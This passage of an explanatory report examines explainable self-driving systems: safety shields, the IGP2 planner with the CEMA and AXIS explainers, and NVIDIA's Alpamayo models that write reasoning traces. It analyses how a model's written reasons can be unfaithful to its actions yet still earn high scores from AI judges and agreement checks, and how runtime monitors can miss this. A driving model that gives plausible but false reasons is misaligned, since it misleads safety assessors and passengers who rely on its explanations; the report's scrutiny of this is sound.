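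### Monitors that block unsafe commands

A system can also keep its neural controller and run a monitor that overrides unsafe commands. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied a type of monitor called a shield. It uses a model of the surroundings to calculate the risk that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a violation of a safety rule within $h$ steps:

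$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\mathrm{risk}(s',h-1)$$

Here $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $\mathrm{risk}(s',h-1)$ is the risk that remains even if the controller acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield blocks any action whose risk is above a chosen limit. If every action exceeds that limit, the shield allows only the least risky one.

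A shield is normally a table too large for a person to read. For a simulated three-lane highway on which the car could change speed, the table had 232,216 entries, and a single equivalent tree had 555 nodes. Rieder and colleagues divided the explanation into smaller trees. One, with 57 nodes, classifies how risky the situation is. The others, with an average of 45 nodes, each give the permitted actions for one class of situation.

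In the braking example, a vehicle is 4 metres from an obstacle and its controller proposes keeping the same speed. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second tree permits only braking because the distance is below 5 metres. A third explanation shows that if the vehicle kept its speed, it would be 2 metres from the obstacle after one step and would hit it even if it then braked.

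If the monitor logs the proposed command, the rule that fired, the measured distance and the command it sent instead, an investigator can faithfully explain why the vehicle braked. The investigator can also tell that the monitor would have allowed the vehicle to keep its speed if the measured distance had been 6 metres. But the log does not explain why the network proposed to keep going or, when no rule fires, why it chose one permitted action over another.

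A readable rule can also be a bad one, like the one-second pause before braking in the Tempe car.

Rieder and colleagues tested their method only in simple simulations of a grid with holes, a highway and a taxiing aircraft. They judged how understandable the explanations were by counting nodes, and did not test them on people. Kuznietsov and colleagues also found no user studies among the monitoring methods they reviewed. They describe a monitor by Schmidt and colleagues that uses a decision tree to check a car's full motion plan, but the monitor was evaluated only on lane changes. Its tree learned by imitating a network trained to drive safely, so it can copy the network wrongly, as VIPER's tree did in toy Pong, and block a safe manoeuvre or allow a dangerous one.

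## Combining both: asking a readable planner why it acted

A passenger who wonders why the car changed lanes can't do much with a planner's list of options and scores, even if the list is correct. One way to help is to pair the readable planner with a post-hoc explainer that answers questions about it. Researchers from the self-driving company Five AI and the universities of Edinburgh and Oxford built a readable planner called IGP2. An Edinburgh group then built CEMA, which explains IGP2's choices by simulating what else could have happened.

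### Inferring where other cars are going

*Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) describes IGP2, a planner that uses a few named manoeuvres: follow the lane, change lanes, turn, give way and stop. IGP2 chains these into longer "macro actions". To exit right, for example, a car follows its lane to the junction, gives way and turns.

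IGP2 treats every other vehicle as if its driver used the same manoeuvres to reach some goal, such as a side road or the far end of the visible road. It infers the goal by asking how efficient the driver's behaviour so far would be if that were the destination. For each goal $G$ it calculates the reward $\hat r$ of the best plan from the place where it first saw the vehicle. It also calculates the reward $\bar r$ of a plan that copies what the vehicle actually did and continues in the best way from there. The likelihood of the observed driving is

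$$L = \exp\big(\beta(\bar r-\hat r)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling factor, set to 1 in the tests. A goal becomes unlikely if the driver would have wasted a lot of reward by approaching it in this way.

Suppose the car ahead has moved into the right-hand lane and slowed down, and take some invented rewards. If its goal is to go straight on, its best plan would have earned a reward of −10 and its actual driving leads to −12, so the likelihood of that driving is $e^{-2}$, or 0.14. If its goal is to turn right, the rewards are −8 and −8.1, and the likelihood is $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.90. If both goals were equally probable at the start, the probability of a right turn is now 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.14), or 87%.

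IGP2 then chooses its own manoeuvre by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and tries the promising ones more often. Once a second, it runs 30 short simulated drives. In each, it samples a goal and a path for every other vehicle from the probabilities just calculated, and tries a sequence of up to five macro actions of its own. The rewards depend on driving time, smoothness and distance to the vehicle in front. After the last drive, IGP2 starts the macro action with the highest estimated reward.

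An engineer can read the planner's settings as well as its results, and may question some of those settings. For example, a simulated collision scored −1, the same as a drive that used up its five macro actions before reaching the goal.

Albrecht and colleagues tested IGP2 in four simulated scenarios, with 100 variations of each. At a junction where another car was waiting to turn, IGP2 finished in 7.2 seconds on average, compared with 12.9 for a version that always let traffic with priority pass first. In the lane-change scenario, the two were almost equal. They also tested a version that planned only for each vehicle's most probable goal and path. When another driver slowed down and then unexpectedly sped up, this version collided in 2–3% of runs, while the full IGP2 had no collisions.

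The simulated drivers chose from IGP2's own list of manoeuvres, and a simulated detector gave 90% probability to the manoeuvre each driver was actually performing. The results therefore provide little evidence about drivers whose manoeuvres are not on the list.

### From one question to 100 simulated futures

Albrecht and colleagues explained IGP2's decisions in prose, scenario by scenario. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, automated this step with CEMA. It improves on *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022), which explained the same planner but referred only to high-level manoeuvres. CEMA works as follows:

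1. Rewind the record to a moment before the manoeuvre that the passenger asked about.
2. Simulate 100 futures from that moment, drawing the other vehicles' goals and paths from IGP2's predictions.
3. Mark each future according to whether the car performs the manoeuvre, and record its rewards, such as the time to the destination and whether there was a collision.
4. Measure which behaviour by other vehicles goes with the manoeuvre, and how the rewards differ with and without it.
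5. Put the strongest results into a sentence.

Gyevnar and colleagues used a conventional sentence generator for the last step instead of a neural one, because they had little annotated data and neural models produce made-up statements. They translated each passenger's question into a machine-readable form by hand, so the tests do not cover how well a car would process a question in ordinary speech.

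The fourth step draws on Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people imagine alternatives to what happened and name as the cause whatever correlates best with the outcome across those alternatives. CEMA therefore leaves out factors that people would be unlikely to mention, which helps make its answers plausible. How faithful the answers are depends on the simulations.

### "Why did you change lanes?"

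Suppose another car cuts in and slows down, the autonomous car moves into the next lane, and a passenger asks why. CEMA rewinds to before the other car slowed and simulates 100 futures. In the example below, the counts and average times to the destination are invented.

| The other car | Lane change | No lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 54 futures, 12 s | 6 futures, 18 s |
| Keeps its speed | 4 futures, 12 s | 36 futures, 11 s |

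The autonomous car changes lanes in 54 of the 60 futures in which the other car slows (90%), but in only 4 of the remaining 40 (10%). Suppose also that a van behind speeds up in 50 of the 100 futures, and that the autonomous car changes lanes in 29 of those and in 29 of the other 50. The van's speed then makes no difference to how often the autonomous car changes lanes.

With many vehicles, there are too many factors to compare one by one, so CEMA fits a logistic regression, which predicts the lane change from all the factors at once and gives each a weight. Here the slowing car would get a weight of about 4.4 and the van would get zero. The 4.4 is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two odds, 9 to 1 and 1 to 9. CEMA would answer that the car changed lanes because the other car was slowing down.

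A passenger may also want to know the purpose of the lane change. CEMA compares the average rewards of futures with and without it, but on these counts the comparison would find no difference in time. The average is 12 seconds with a lane change and (6 × 18 + 36 × 11) / 42, also 12 seconds, without one. Changing lanes saves six seconds when the other car slows, but the average does not show this because the road ahead stayed clear in most of the futures without a lane change.

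CEMA therefore runs a second set of simulations, starting just before the lane change. Gyevnar and colleagues chose this moment because the planner's rewards depend only on what happens from then on. Starting there also helps with the averages, because the other car is already slowing. If the car changes lanes in 90 of the new simulations and takes 12 seconds, and stays in lane in 10 and takes 18, CEMA would answer that changing lanes saves time.

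Gyevnar and colleagues liken this comparison to a randomised trial, which assigns treatment by chance. Here, however, the planner chooses when to change lanes, partly in response to the other cars. The other cars' behaviour can still distort the result if it varies after the second starting point.

An effect of a manoeuvre can also be mistaken for its cause. If a van brakes because the car has just moved in front of it, its braking will correlate with lane changes without having caused them. CEMA therefore analyses the other vehicles' actions before the manoeuvre separately from their actions during and after it.

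### CEMA's tests and its human raters

Gyevnar and colleagues applied CEMA to the four scenarios in which Albrecht and colleagues had tested IGP2. In the lane-change scenario, CEMA's first explanation was that the manoeuvre would "decrease the time to goal". The response to a follow-up "why?" was that the other vehicle would be slower, and the response to a second was that it would "decelerate and turn right". CEMA's explanations matched those given by Albrecht and colleagues in all four scenarios, but the comparison isn't independent because Gyevnar and Albrecht worked on both papers.

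CEMA found the same causes when the number of vehicles in the lane-change scenario increased to 20, which gave it 180 factors to sort through. It also found the same causes when it used far fewer than 100 futures.

In another test, the researchers made IGP2's predictions about other drivers less accurate. CEMA already adjusts these predictions so that improbable behaviour appears in some of the futures. It replaces each probability $\theta_i$ with

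$$\phi_i=\frac{\theta_i+\alpha}{1+d\alpha}$$

where $d$ is the number of possibilities and $\alpha$ is normally 0.1. Two goals with probabilities of 98% and 2% would become 90% and 10%. The researchers raised $\alpha$ in steps to about 32, at which the same two goals would be almost equally probable, and CEMA's ranking of causes changed little.

That is reassuring if the planner's only error is in how probable it considers each behaviour. But the adjustment can only shift probability between behaviours that IGP2 already includes. If a driver might reverse out of a parking space and the simulator has no such manoeuvre, none of the 100 futures will contain it, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

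Some of CEMA's answers are also too confident. In the junction scenario, its answer to the passenger was that a collision "would not have occurred". Even if all 100 simulated futures were collision-free, the true collision rate in the simulator could be as high as about 3%.

To find out what people thought of CEMA's explanations, the team first asked 54 people to watch animated videos of driving scenarios and explain the car's behaviour in their own words. It selected 25 good explanations for each of the four scenarios and mixed them with five from CEMA. Another 200 people then rated random samples. When CEMA's explanations were not marked, people rated the human ones about 0.2 points lower than CEMA's on a five-point scale. When CEMA's were marked in bold, the difference was not statistically significant.

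These ratings measure plausibility, since the raters could see how the car moved but not how it had planned.

The researchers also asked half of the raters about their trust in self-driving cars before they read the explanations, and the other half afterwards. Trust was about 0.1 points higher in the second group. For example, average agreement with a statement about feeling safe relying on a self-driving car was 2.6 instead of 2.4. But the raters had read a mixture of human and CEMA explanations, so the difference may not be due to CEMA. The study also cannot show whether the explanations led to appropriate reliance, because the raters never had to decide whether to intervene.

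Several raters commented that they would prefer more cautious driving. This objection is to the manoeuvre itself, so a better explanation would not settle it.

### What the readable planner contributes

CEMA needs a model that can simulate how the car and the traffic around it would behave from a given moment. A neural planner could supply the car's part of that model, so the planner doesn't strictly have to be readable. IGP2's readability still helps. Passengers' questions and CEMA's answers can both use the planner's named manoeuvres, and its separate rewards for time, comfort and safety let CEMA explain what a manoeuvre was for. Engineers can also check an answer against the planner. If CEMA attributes a lane change to another vehicle being about to turn right, they can look up the probability that IGP2 assigned to that turn.

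The two parts also suit different people. A developer who wants to know why IGP2 expected a right turn can read the two rewards behind the 87% without running more simulations, while a passenger can ask CEMA.

The quality of CEMA's explanations depends most on its simulator. In the tests, CEMA used IGP2's own predictions and search, so the futures it simulated showed what this planner would do. If engineers paired CEMA with a simulator in which the car brakes earlier than the real one, its explanations would fit the simulated car but not the real one.

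### Frameworks for whole vehicles

Kuznietsov and colleagues propose SafeX, a framework that would extend this kind of combination to every stage of driving. An "explainable monitoring system" between the car and its users would check each module's output and use information from the modules to answer questions. If a monitor detected unexpected behavior in a black-box module, a readable module could take over.

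They sketch two versions:

| Stage | If the modules are black boxes | If the modules are readable |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Heat maps, plus a separate pedestrian detector based on named concepts to check the main one | A concept bottleneck |
| Decision | A surrogate that gives causal explanations, plus a decision tree that checks each plan | Tree search over named manoeuvres, as in IGP2 |
| Action | A surrogate that groups similar control signals | A neural controller with a readable final step |

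In the black-box version of SafeX, the surrogate for the planner is an earlier explainer by Gyevnar and co-authors, which was also based on IGP2. Because IGP2 is not driving the car in this version, the surrogate can match the manoeuvre and still give the wrong reason, just as a decision tree that imitates a network can. CEMA could explain a lane change by IGP2 in the same words, but its explanation would be faithful because IGP2 chose the manoeuvre.

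Other frameworks are less detailed. Omeiza and colleagues place an "explainer" between the user and the car's modules. Atakishiyev and colleagues propose having an end-to-end car explain every action, and using these explanations in simulation and road tests to check that the car complies with safety regulations. Kuznietsov and colleagues object that this second framework does not specify how different explanation methods would fit into it. SafeX does specify the methods, but it is also only an untested concept.

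The case for hybrids in robotics is also theoretical. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Autonomous Robot Decision Making* maps explanation methods to perception, decision and action, and concludes that effective explanation "requires a hybrid integration strategy". The paper bases this conclusion on a literature review and its own framework, and leaves empirical validation to future work. The mapping may help designers, but it can't establish that a hybrid is required, or even that one works better than a readable model alone. Halilovic (2025), in *Explainable Robot Navigation*, pursues a different kind of hybrid, combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning to explain how robots navigate.

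### A language model with and without a simulator

CEMA's successor, AXIS, partly tests whether a combination works better than one of its parts. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) replaces CEMA's statistics with a language model that queries a driving simulator. The model can add or remove a vehicle, make one behave differently, or check what a vehicle was doing at a given time. It uses the result to draft an explanation, then sends another query, for up to ten rounds. The planners in the simulator are similar to IGP2.

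The researchers compared five language models with and without access to the simulator, in ten scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored the explanations. It judged the correctness of each explanation by comparing it with one the researchers had written. After reading each explanation, it also had to choose the car's next action from four options.

| Language model | Correctness (1–5), without → with simulator | Preference (1–5), without → with simulator | Next action chosen correctly, without → with simulator |
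|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, but part of the gain probably comes from how the researchers chose the explanations. AXIS wrote one explanation per round, for an average of about five, and the researchers used the one with the best combined score for correctness and preference. The language model on its own had no rounds to choose from. Picking the best of five attempts would raise the average score even if the simulator contributed nothing.

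The predictions are a fairer test because the researchers did not use them directly to select explanations. With explanations written using the simulator, the judge chose the next action more accurately for two models and less accurately for three. Its accuracy at identifying the car's overall goal rose for four models and stayed the same for the fifth. The judge identified the goal 56% of the time with no explanation, 45% to 59% with explanations written without the simulator, and 50% to 73% with explanations written using it. This is modest evidence that simulation adds useful information. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 22 questions. If so, an increase from 59% to 73% would be three more correct answers.

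Preference scores fell for three models. Gyevnár and colleagues found that the judge often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, details that people might consider unnecessary. They plan to repeat the evaluation with people.

The experiment also uses the same planner throughout, so it can't show what a readable planner adds to a post-hoc explainer. To find out, researchers could give one group IGP2's probabilities and scores, a second group CEMA's sentences and a third group both, then ask everyone to predict what the car will do in new situations. Neither the CEMA nor the AXIS evaluation made this comparison.

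### Delays, disagreements and shared errors

Answers based on simulation can take a lot of computing. IGP2 needs 30 simulated drives to plan once. If the car replanned every second within each of CEMA's futures, a ten-second future would need 300 drives, and 100 futures would need 30,000. CEMA could use fewer futures, since its ranking was stable with small samples. A supervisor in an emergency could not wait for such an answer. Kuznietsov and colleagues say that monitors also must not be slow or use resources that the car needs for driving.

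Explanations from different methods may also appear to contradict each other. Suppose a car brakes near a school, and a heat map of its pedestrian detector highlights a crossing guard's vest, while a CEMA-style explainer attributes the braking to a child. The two explanations can both be correct if the detector has learned to report a child wherever it detects a vest. The heat map shows what led the detector to report a child, and the explainer shows how the planner responded to that report. An engineer who compares them can find the detector's fault, which would be easy to miss from either explanation alone.

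If two explanations of the same step disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and somebody has to run a further test to find out which. If a car shows both to its passenger, the passenger is left to resolve the disagreement.

Kuznietsov and colleagues argue for several layers of explanation and monitoring, based on the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which a fault causes harm only if it passes through a hole in every layer. If two monitors fail independently and each misses 10% of faults, together they miss only 1%. But if both miss a fault because they rely on the same incorrect object list, the second monitor doesn't help catch it. More layers also bring more false alarms. If each of two monitors independently raises a false alarm on 5% of trips, nearly 10% of trips will have at least one.

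CEMA was tested in a simulator that supplied the true position and speed of every vehicle, so the tests did not include errors in the object list. Uber's software in Tempe did not have this information, and it mispredicted the woman's path until shortly before the crash. If someone had asked a CEMA-style explainer a few seconds earlier why the car was not braking, it could have answered that the object on the left would stay out of the car's path. That answer would have been faithful to the planner but wrong about the woman, and running more simulations from the same object list would not have revealed the error. A monitor would have had to check the lidar data to catch it.

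## A driving model that writes its reasons: NVIDIA's Alpamayo

Alpamayo is a family of vision-language-action models from NVIDIA, which also built PilotNet. Before it plans a path, an Alpamayo model can write a reasoning trace, a sentence or two that names a driving decision and its causes. In one published example, the model writes that the car is nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers.

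Alpamayo writes a reason first and then uses it as one of the inputs to the trajectory. The BDD-OIA model described earlier chose an action first and a reason afterwards, so an engineer could delete its reasons without changing the driving. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe Alpamayo's approach in *Alpamayo-R1* as a bridge between readable reasoning and precise control. They want the written reasoning to help the car drive as well as explain what it does. Whether it explains the driving depends on how the words are connected to the steering and brakes.

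### From images to words to a trajectory

In the main experiments, the model received video from two front cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. It then worked in four steps:

1. A vision encoder turns each image into tokens, which are lists of numbers. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
2. A vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason, processes these tokens together with the recent motion and any text input, such as a route instruction.
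3. It writes the trace one token at a time. Here a token is a word or part of a word, and each one depends on everything before it.
4. A smaller network, the trajectory decoder, produces the planned motion.

The decoder outputs 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and the curvature of the path, and simple equations of motion convert the pairs into positions. If the car is moving at 10 metres a second and the first pair is −3 metres per second squared and zero curvature, the car slows to 9.7 metres a second and moves 0.985 metres straight ahead.

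The decoder starts with random numbers in all 64 pairs and improves them in five or ten small steps:

$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, f(a_t, o, \text{Reason})$$

Here $a_t$ is the unfinished set of controls, $\delta$ is the step size, $o$ stands for the images and recent motion, and $f$ is the network's estimate of how the controls should change. Because the starting numbers are random, the same scene and words can lead to different trajectories.

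The formula contains $o$ as well as the reason, which matters for explanation. Each layer of the vision-language model stores two lists of numbers for every token. The key determines how relevant the token is to a later calculation, and the value holds the information the token passes on. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that each layer of the decoder draws on all the keys and values from the matching layer of the vision-language model. These cover the images, the recent motion, the prompt and the trace.

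The decoder combines the stored values $v_j$ in a weighted average:

$$\sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $k_j$ is the key of token $j$, $q$ is a list of numbers that the decoder compares with each key, and $d$ is the length of that list.

Suppose the model writes "slowing for the cones" while the image also shows a child in the road. For simplicity, consider only two tokens, an image token for the child with $q\cdot k/\sqrt{d} = 3$ and the word "cones" with $q\cdot k/\sqrt{d} = 0$. Their weights are then 0.95 and 0.05. The car could brake almost entirely because of the child, as it should, even though the trace mentions only the cones.

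The stored values for the words can also contain information that a person wouldn't get from reading the words. The vision-language model drew on the images when it wrote "cones", so the value it stored for that word may encode where the cones are. This resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck.

If the decoder received only the written words, an investigator could be sure that the text contained everything about the scene that influenced the trajectory. But a couple of sentences can't give the position of every cone to within a few centimetres, so such a car would probably drive badly. Alpamayo's decoder needs the images to drive well. Because it receives them, nobody can assume that its trajectory follows from the words, so the trace is readable but doesn't provide in-model transparency.

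### Where the reasons in the training data come from

Wang and colleagues found three common faults in older datasets of driving explanations. Some explanations gave vague advice to be careful, some listed facts irrelevant to the decision, such as sunny weather, and some mentioned causes that appeared only later in the video. To avoid these faults, the team built its own "chain of causation" dataset with 700,000 video segments.

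Labelling starts with a key moment. If the driver reacted to something, the key moment is usually half a second before the car's behaviour changed. If the driver was preparing for a manoeuvre, such as by waiting for a gap in the next lane, the team marks a longer period and takes key moments from it.

A human annotator first watches only the two seconds before the key moment and notes anything that might influence the decision, such as a pedestrian, a traffic light or a narrow lane. The annotator then watches the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and picks the decision from a fixed list of seven options for speed and eight for steering. The written trace may include only causes from the first two seconds, along with the route and traffic rules where they apply. If a driver slows down and a cyclist comes into view three seconds later, the annotator can't give the cyclist as the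 reason, as someone who watched the whole clip at once might.

A second annotator checks each trace, and experienced auditors check 10% to 20% of them again. One rule is to prefer the most immediate cause. If a car stops behind another car at a red light, the trace should give the car in front as the cause, not the light. This keeps traces short, but a reader can't tell from such a trace whether the model detected the light.

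People verified only about a tenth of the data. For the rest, the team used vision-language models such as GPT-5, which received the video and the car's recorded motion. Wang and colleagues also used GPT-5 to evaluate 2,000 samples through true-or-false questions about the decision, its causes and the link between them. Its evaluations agreed with those of humans 92% of the time. By this measure, the structured traces scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. GPT-5 may have been evaluating its own output, although its agreement with human evaluators is some reassurance.

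Outsiders can check very little of this. NVIDIA keeps the training data private and has published 2,077 human-verified labels, according to *LLM Info*, its August 2026 overview of the model family.

The two-second rule removes hindsight about causes, but the traces are still other people's interpretations, because nobody asked the drivers why they braked. If a driver slowed because she remembered a bad junction, her trace would give a visible cause instead. A model trained on these traces learns to write what an observer would say about a human driver. The traces contain no information about how the model itself chooses a trajectory, so imitating them can make its reasons plausible but does not ensure that they are faithful.

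### Three rewards

Wang and colleagues note that a model trained only by imitation may invent causes that are not in the scene, or write one thing and do another. They therefore added reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model produces several outputs, each with a reasoning trace and a trajectory, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. An output's relative score is its reward minus the group's average. If three outputs earn 2, 5 and 5, the average is 4 and their relative scores are −2, 1 and 1.

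Another AI model, such as DeepSeek-R1, provides the reward for reasoning quality. It receives the camera images from the key moment, the dataset's trace and the new trace, and scores the new trace from 0 to 5 by how well it matches the behaviour and causes in the dataset's trace.

To check whether the reasoning agrees with the action, a program converts the trajectory into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". It then extracts the intended behaviour from the reasoning trace and compares the two. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 if either doesn't match or the program can't interpret the trace.

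The reward for trajectory quality is

$$r_{\text{traj}} = \lambda_1 \lVert x_{\text{pred}} - x_{\text{expert}}\rVert^2 + \lambda_2\, \mathbb{I}[\text{collision}] + \lambda_3\, J$$

where $x_{\text{pred}}$ is the model's trajectory, $x_{\text{expert}}$ is the human driver's, $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the planned path hits something and 0 otherwise, and $J$ measures jerk, or how abruptly the acceleration changes. All three terms measure something bad, so the weights $\lambda$ must be negative for this to work as a reward.

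The agreement reward depends on what the car does, not why. If Alpamayo braked for a crossing guard's vest, as in the earlier example, and wrote "braking for the child", the program would find braking in both the text and the trajectory and award a 1. The reasoning score would also be high, because the human-style label would mention the child too. A model can therefore score well on both while giving a false reason. A reward for faithfulness would have to depend on what the model does when the child is removed from the images.

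### NVIDIA's results and their baselines

Wang and colleagues measured planning accuracy by training three versions of a small model with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and testing them on difficult recorded scenes. Each version proposed six trajectories. The error is the average distance, over six seconds, between the human driver's path and the closest of the six trajectories.

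| Training data | Error |
|---|---|
| Trajectories only | 0.994 m |
| Trajectories and simple action labels | 0.928 m |
| Trajectories and full reasoning traces | 0.868 m |

This is the source of NVIDIA's claim of "up to a 12% improvement". About half of the gain came from action labels alone, which contain no reasons. The measure is also generous because it depends on knowing which of the model's six proposals a human would have followed, which isn't known on the road. On more typical scenes the full traces helped less, cutting the error by 4.8% with route information and by less than 2% without it.

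The team also had the model drive in a simulator, in 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each. Other road users repeated their recorded movements and could not react to the car. The model left the drivable area in 11% of scenarios, compared with 17% for a version trained only on trajectories, and had a close encounter with another road user in 3%, compared with 4%. NVIDIA reported these as reductions of 35% and 25%. The off-road result is the more convincing of the two. The evidence for fewer close encounters is very weak, because the drop was from three scenarios to about two, and the margins of error were 3 and 2 percentage points.

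The headline figures later changed. In the January 2026 revision of the abstract, Wang and colleagues claim a 35% reduction in close encounters but don't give the underlying rates or an off-road figure. NVIDIA's catalogue page for a later model, Alpamayo 1.5, repeated the original percentages, followed by a leftover reminder to update them for the 10-billion-parameter version.

The most useful experiment for judging the traces compares combinations of rewards, again on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. "Safety" in the last row appears to be the trajectory reward or a part of it.

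| Rewards | Average distance from human path | Reasoning score (0–5) | Reasoning–action agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, agreement and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When the team rewarded only the reasoning, the traces scored much higher and became more plausible, but they matched the car's planned motion less often. A trace that describes a different manoeuvre can't explain the one the car makes, though agreement between the two does not prove that the trace is faithful.

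Adding the agreement reward fixed most of this. The 37% improvement in consistency that NVIDIA claims is the rise from 0.62 to 0.85. When the model was trained with all the rewards, 17% of outputs still failed the check, though some may have failed only because the program couldn't interpret the text.

The reasoning scores, including the reported 45% improvement, came from an AI judge. Training had rewarded the model for high scores from the same kind of judge. A rule-based program calculated the agreement scores, and the other two columns come from comparing trajectories with recordings and obstacles.

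It is also unclear how far the agreement scores apply to a car on the road. In training, the vision-language model learns to write each trajectory as 128 tokens, which makes reinforcement learning easier. When the car drives, the separate decoder produces the trajectory. Wang and colleagues do not say which of the two produced the trajectories they scored. The result may also not apply to the first public model, because NVIDIA lists reinforcement learning as a feature of Alpamayo 1.5 but not of Alpamayo 1.

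Writing the trace takes up most of the model's running time. On a powerful workstation graphics card, the whole process took 99 milliseconds, just under the 100 that Wang and colleagues give as the usual limit for driving. Writing 40 tokens of reasoning took 70 of those milliseconds, and a version without reasoning took 29 in total. At 30 mph, a car travels nearly a metre in 70 milliseconds. The team also drove a test car through city streets without human intervention, but did not report the distance or the number of trips.

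### From a teacher to a model on board

NVIDIA released a model with about 10 billion parameters in December 2025 and renamed it Alpamayo 1 the following month. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025) specifies four cameras instead of the two used in the paper's experiments and reports results on different tests, so the paper's scores don't describe the public model.

According to IT-Online's report on the January launch, NVIDIA intended Alpamayo to serve as a teacher model "rather than running directly in-vehicle". Developers would use it to train smaller models for their own cars, a process called distillation.

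Distillation can copy a model's driving without its written reasons. Suppose the teacher writes "yielding to the cyclist" and slows down, and a developer trains a smaller model to copy only the trajectory. The smaller model will also slow down but won't write anything. An engineer could show the same video to the teacher and read its trace, but the teacher would then be only a surrogate for the smaller model.

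In August 2026, NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters. In simulation, it drove an average of 1.50 km between incidents in which it left the road or had a close encounter, compared with 1.37 km for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.73 km for Alpamayo 1. The margins of error for the two newer models overlap.

On NVIDIA's benchmark for reasoning in unfamiliar scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.414. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502, though it was not driving a car. A high score therefore shows that a model can give good reasons for driving in a certain way, but not that those reasons control how it drives.

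Alpamayo 2 Edge, released in November, is meant to run in the car itself. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model that turns camera images into a trajectory in 160 to 190 milliseconds on DRIVE AGX Thor, the company's in-vehicle computer. A car at 30 mph covers more than 2 metres in that time. To save computing power, the model writes a reasoning trace only when needed, not during routine driving.

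Without a trace, an investigator has only the stored inputs and the planned trajectory, as with any end-to-end model. Alpamayo 2 Edge can also answer questions about a scene, but its answer to "why did you slow down?" after the event would be a post-hoc explanation, which someone would have to check against the trajectory.

If the model decides whether to write a trace based on its own view of the scene, it may write nothing when it has missed a hazard. A model that mispredicted a pedestrian's path, as Uber's software did in Tempe, might treat the road as clear and leave no trace in a case where investigators would most want one. They would at least need a record of why the model skipped the reasoning.

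NVIDIA developed Alpamayo 2 Edge with the help of AlpaJudge, a model that scores reasoning traces. AlpaJudge can score a trace with or without a reference answer, and developers can use the scores as rewards or to select training data. The company calibrated AlpaJudge against human judgements, which should make the scores a better guide to what people consider good reasoning but doesn't test whether the reasoning influenced the trajectory.

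In December, NVIDIA (2026) extended Alpamayo 2 Edge to humanoid robots, other mobile robots and off-road vehicles. The robot version takes camera images and written instructions and predicts where the robot should go next.

In August, NVIDIA expected the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models in late 2026 or early 2027, and none of these releases shows that people are already riding in one. Alpamayo models had more than 600,000 downloads by then, but Marco Pavone, who directs NVIDIA's autonomous-vehicle research, warned against treating downloads as evidence of use in production. Waymo and Tesla run their own systems, so Alpamayo's traces are not evidence about how their cars make decisions.

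### NVIDIA's case for written reasons

NVIDIA argues that a trace makes a driving decision "inspectable and auditable". If a car makes a mistake, engineers can use the trace to work out whether perception, reasoning or trajectory generation was at fault.

Two examples from Wang and colleagues support this. In a construction zone, an early version of the model wrote that it was following a red car and reacting to no obstacles, which suggested that it had failed to take the barriers into account. At a stop sign, the same version wrote that the car should stop and then accelerate, but it planned a trajectory in which the car stopped halfway and never set off again. The text was right, but the planned motion didn't follow it. These faults would have been harder to tell apart from the trajectories alone.

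Traces can help with debugging even if some are unfaithful. An engineer can use a trace, as with a heat map, to guess what influenced the model, then check the guess by changing the scene. Because traces are in ordinary language, the engineer can also search thousands of drives for words such as "barrier" or "school bus".

Wang and colleagues also expect traces to allow safety checks while the car is driving. A monitor could compare the text with the trajectory, as the agreement reward does, and slow the car if they conflict. It might have caught the error at the stop sign. It would have missed the error in the construction zone if the trajectory also ignored the barriers, because the text and trajectory would have agreed.

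NVIDIA presents Alpamayo's explanations as a reason to trust it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the launch that Alpamayo lets cars "explain their driving decisions", according to IT-Online. NVIDIA proposes that cars could tell passengers their reasons aloud and answer questions. It also wants to use the model's reasoning traces as evidence in safety validation under ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles.

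These uses depend much more on faithfulness. For example, a safety assessor who reads "braking for the child" in a thousand traces may conclude that the car brakes for children, but that conclusion is justified only if the child caused the braking. NVIDIA's published scores measure how well the traces match the labels and the planned motion, so an assessor would also need tests that change the words and the images separately and record the effect on the trajectory.

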